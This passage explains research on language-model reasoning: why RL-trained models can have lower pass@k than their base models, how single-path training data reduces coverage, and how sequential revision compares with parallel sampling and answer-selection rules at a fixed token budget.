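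Lower entropy only partly explains why RL-trained models can have lower pass@k than their base models. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL-trained model until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities for every choice in the chain, including the digits of a sum, and can't restore the original balance between approaches.

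### Longer or different RL

The most common reply is that these RL runs were too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues took this view in May 2025 in *ProRL*, claiming in the subtitle that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries". *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) cites *ProRL* and takes the opposite view in its subtitle, *How Reinforcement Learning Constrains Language Models*.

More recent evidence lies in between. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that short RL mostly teaches a small mathematics model to format its answers, while longer training adds a modest gain in reasoning. The study also tested the base model on 29 GSM8K problems that it had got wrong under greedy decoding and the RL-trained model had got right. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. This supports Yue and colleagues, but these are school word problems, the kind one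 would most expect a base model to solve given enough attempts.

Changing the RL algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. On held-out problems, the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. Sampling 32 chains per problem instead of 8 during training raised pass@k a little, but the base model still overtook the trained one. A penalty for moving away from the base model, which one might expect to preserve variety, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

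The choice of training problems may matter more. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments with artificial word problems, RL worked best on problems slightly beyond those in pretraining. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models trained mostly on problems from GSM8K and MATH, many of which the base models could already solve.

Some of the dispute is about what "the base model could already do it" means. Any model that gives every token some probability will write every possible proof if it has enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, so the claim is only meaningful for a stated number of attempts, k. If a solution turns up once in 1,000 chains, a program that can check the answers can find it. For a person with no way to check them, RL that makes the solution appear in half the chains has added something new in practice.

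### Forks in the training data

SFT can also reduce pass@k, so RL may not be the root of the problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of *coverage*, meaning pass@k at large k, to "forks in the road". These are points in a trace where several continuations look equally good and the text gives no reason for the one that follows. A training set usually contains only the path that worked, so the model learns to commit to a path without learning how to choose it.

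The test used small models and problems about chains of variables, such as m = n + 12 and k = m + 3. Several chains start from the same variable, and only one leads to the variable in the question. Working forwards therefore requires choosing a chain at the first step, while working backwards from the question requires no choice.

Models trained on backward solutions soon reached near-perfect pass@k at every k and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising during training, but pass@k at large k rose and then fell. These models had become very confident at the fork, whether they picked the right branch or the wrong one. When forward solutions included a short reason for each choice of branch, pass@k at large k no longer collapsed, which suggests that the forward order alone did not cause the fall. RL on the same task produced the same difference between forward and backward solutions.

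The second experiment compared two training sets of GSM8K problems, each with half its solutions in ordinary language and half in Python code. Each problem had only one kind of solution in the first set and both kinds in the second. The model trained on the first set learned to assign high probability to either code or ordinary language for each question, and its coverage fell sharply with further training, while coverage fell only slightly with the second set.

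A model's reasoning can branch at the first word. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 tend to write long chains with many checks if they start with "Okay", and short, direct ones if they start with "To". The model often picks the wrong kind, which can cause both underthinking and overthinking. It usually answered too directly when asked for 6 + 3 in base 7, and starting with "Okay" raised accuracy on such questions by up to 60%. When asked for the capital of a country, it wrote too much and did better with "To".

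Nguyen and colleagues recovered some of the lost coverage without more training by having a program pick the first token of each chain at random from the model's eight most likely ones. The model then generated the rest. Late in training, this gave clearly higher pass@k than ordinary sampling, and for 8 to 32 attempts it also beat raising the temperature. So the model could still use the other approaches but had almost stopped starting chains with them.

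These experiments changed little besides the data, so they are good evidence that the data caused the results. But the trained models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and the problems were simple. The results don't contradict the finding that distillation raised pass@k at every k. In the forward task, coverage rose before it fell, which suggests that a model can first gain new skills from traces and then lose variety as training continues on the same data.

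### One long chain or many short ones

With a limit of 32,000 tokens, a user can let a model write one long chain or eight chains of 4,000 tokens. If each short chain independently has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of the eight is right is 57%. A fresh chain also isn't affected by another chain's mistakes or by its tendency to return to the same idea. But if the problem needs 10,000 tokens of steps that each depend on the last, no number of 4,000-token chains will solve it.

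Running more separate chains also brings diminishing returns. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that once the easy problems are solved, each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation. A problem with a 10% success rate needs about 7 chains for an even chance of at least one right answer, one with a 1% rate needs about 69, and one with a 0.1% rate needs about 693.

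Recent comparisons using the same number of tokens mostly favour sequential attempts over independent ones. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models on three benchmarks and found that chains that build on earlier attempts beat a majority vote over independent chains in 95.6% of configurations. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports a smaller advantage on competitive programming. A single attempt of about 60,000 tokens solved 34% of the problems. With 160,000 tokens per problem, independent attempts solved about 45% and sequential ones about 49%.

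In both papers, "sequential" means that the model revises an earlier attempt over several rounds. Unlike in one unbroken chain, the model makes a new start each round, with a finished attempt to work from. By contrast, forcing s1 to continue the same chain with "Wait" gained very little. The results support building on earlier attempts more than making a single chain as long as possible.

The best choice probably also depends on the subject. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for not showing users which method suits a particular kind of task. Token count is also only a rough measure of computation, because attention processes more text for each token late in a long chain.

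The rule for picking the final answer can affect accuracy as much as the way the chains are written. Wang and colleagues compared majority voting with taking the answer from the shortest chain. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 73.8% with one chain. Voting over 16 chains gave 79.7%, and taking the shortest gave 83.2%. If all 16 chains run at once, the shortest is usually the first to finish, so the other 15 can stop then, which takes much less compute than running all 16 to the end.

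Extra rounds and parallel threads also work well together. In the programming study, the gains from further rounds eventually levelled off. Running up to 16 threads in parallel, each with 16 rounds of checking and revision, raised accuracy further but used up to 7.6 million tokens per problem. Parallel threads use tokens less efficiently than extra rounds, but they finish sooner because they run at the same time.
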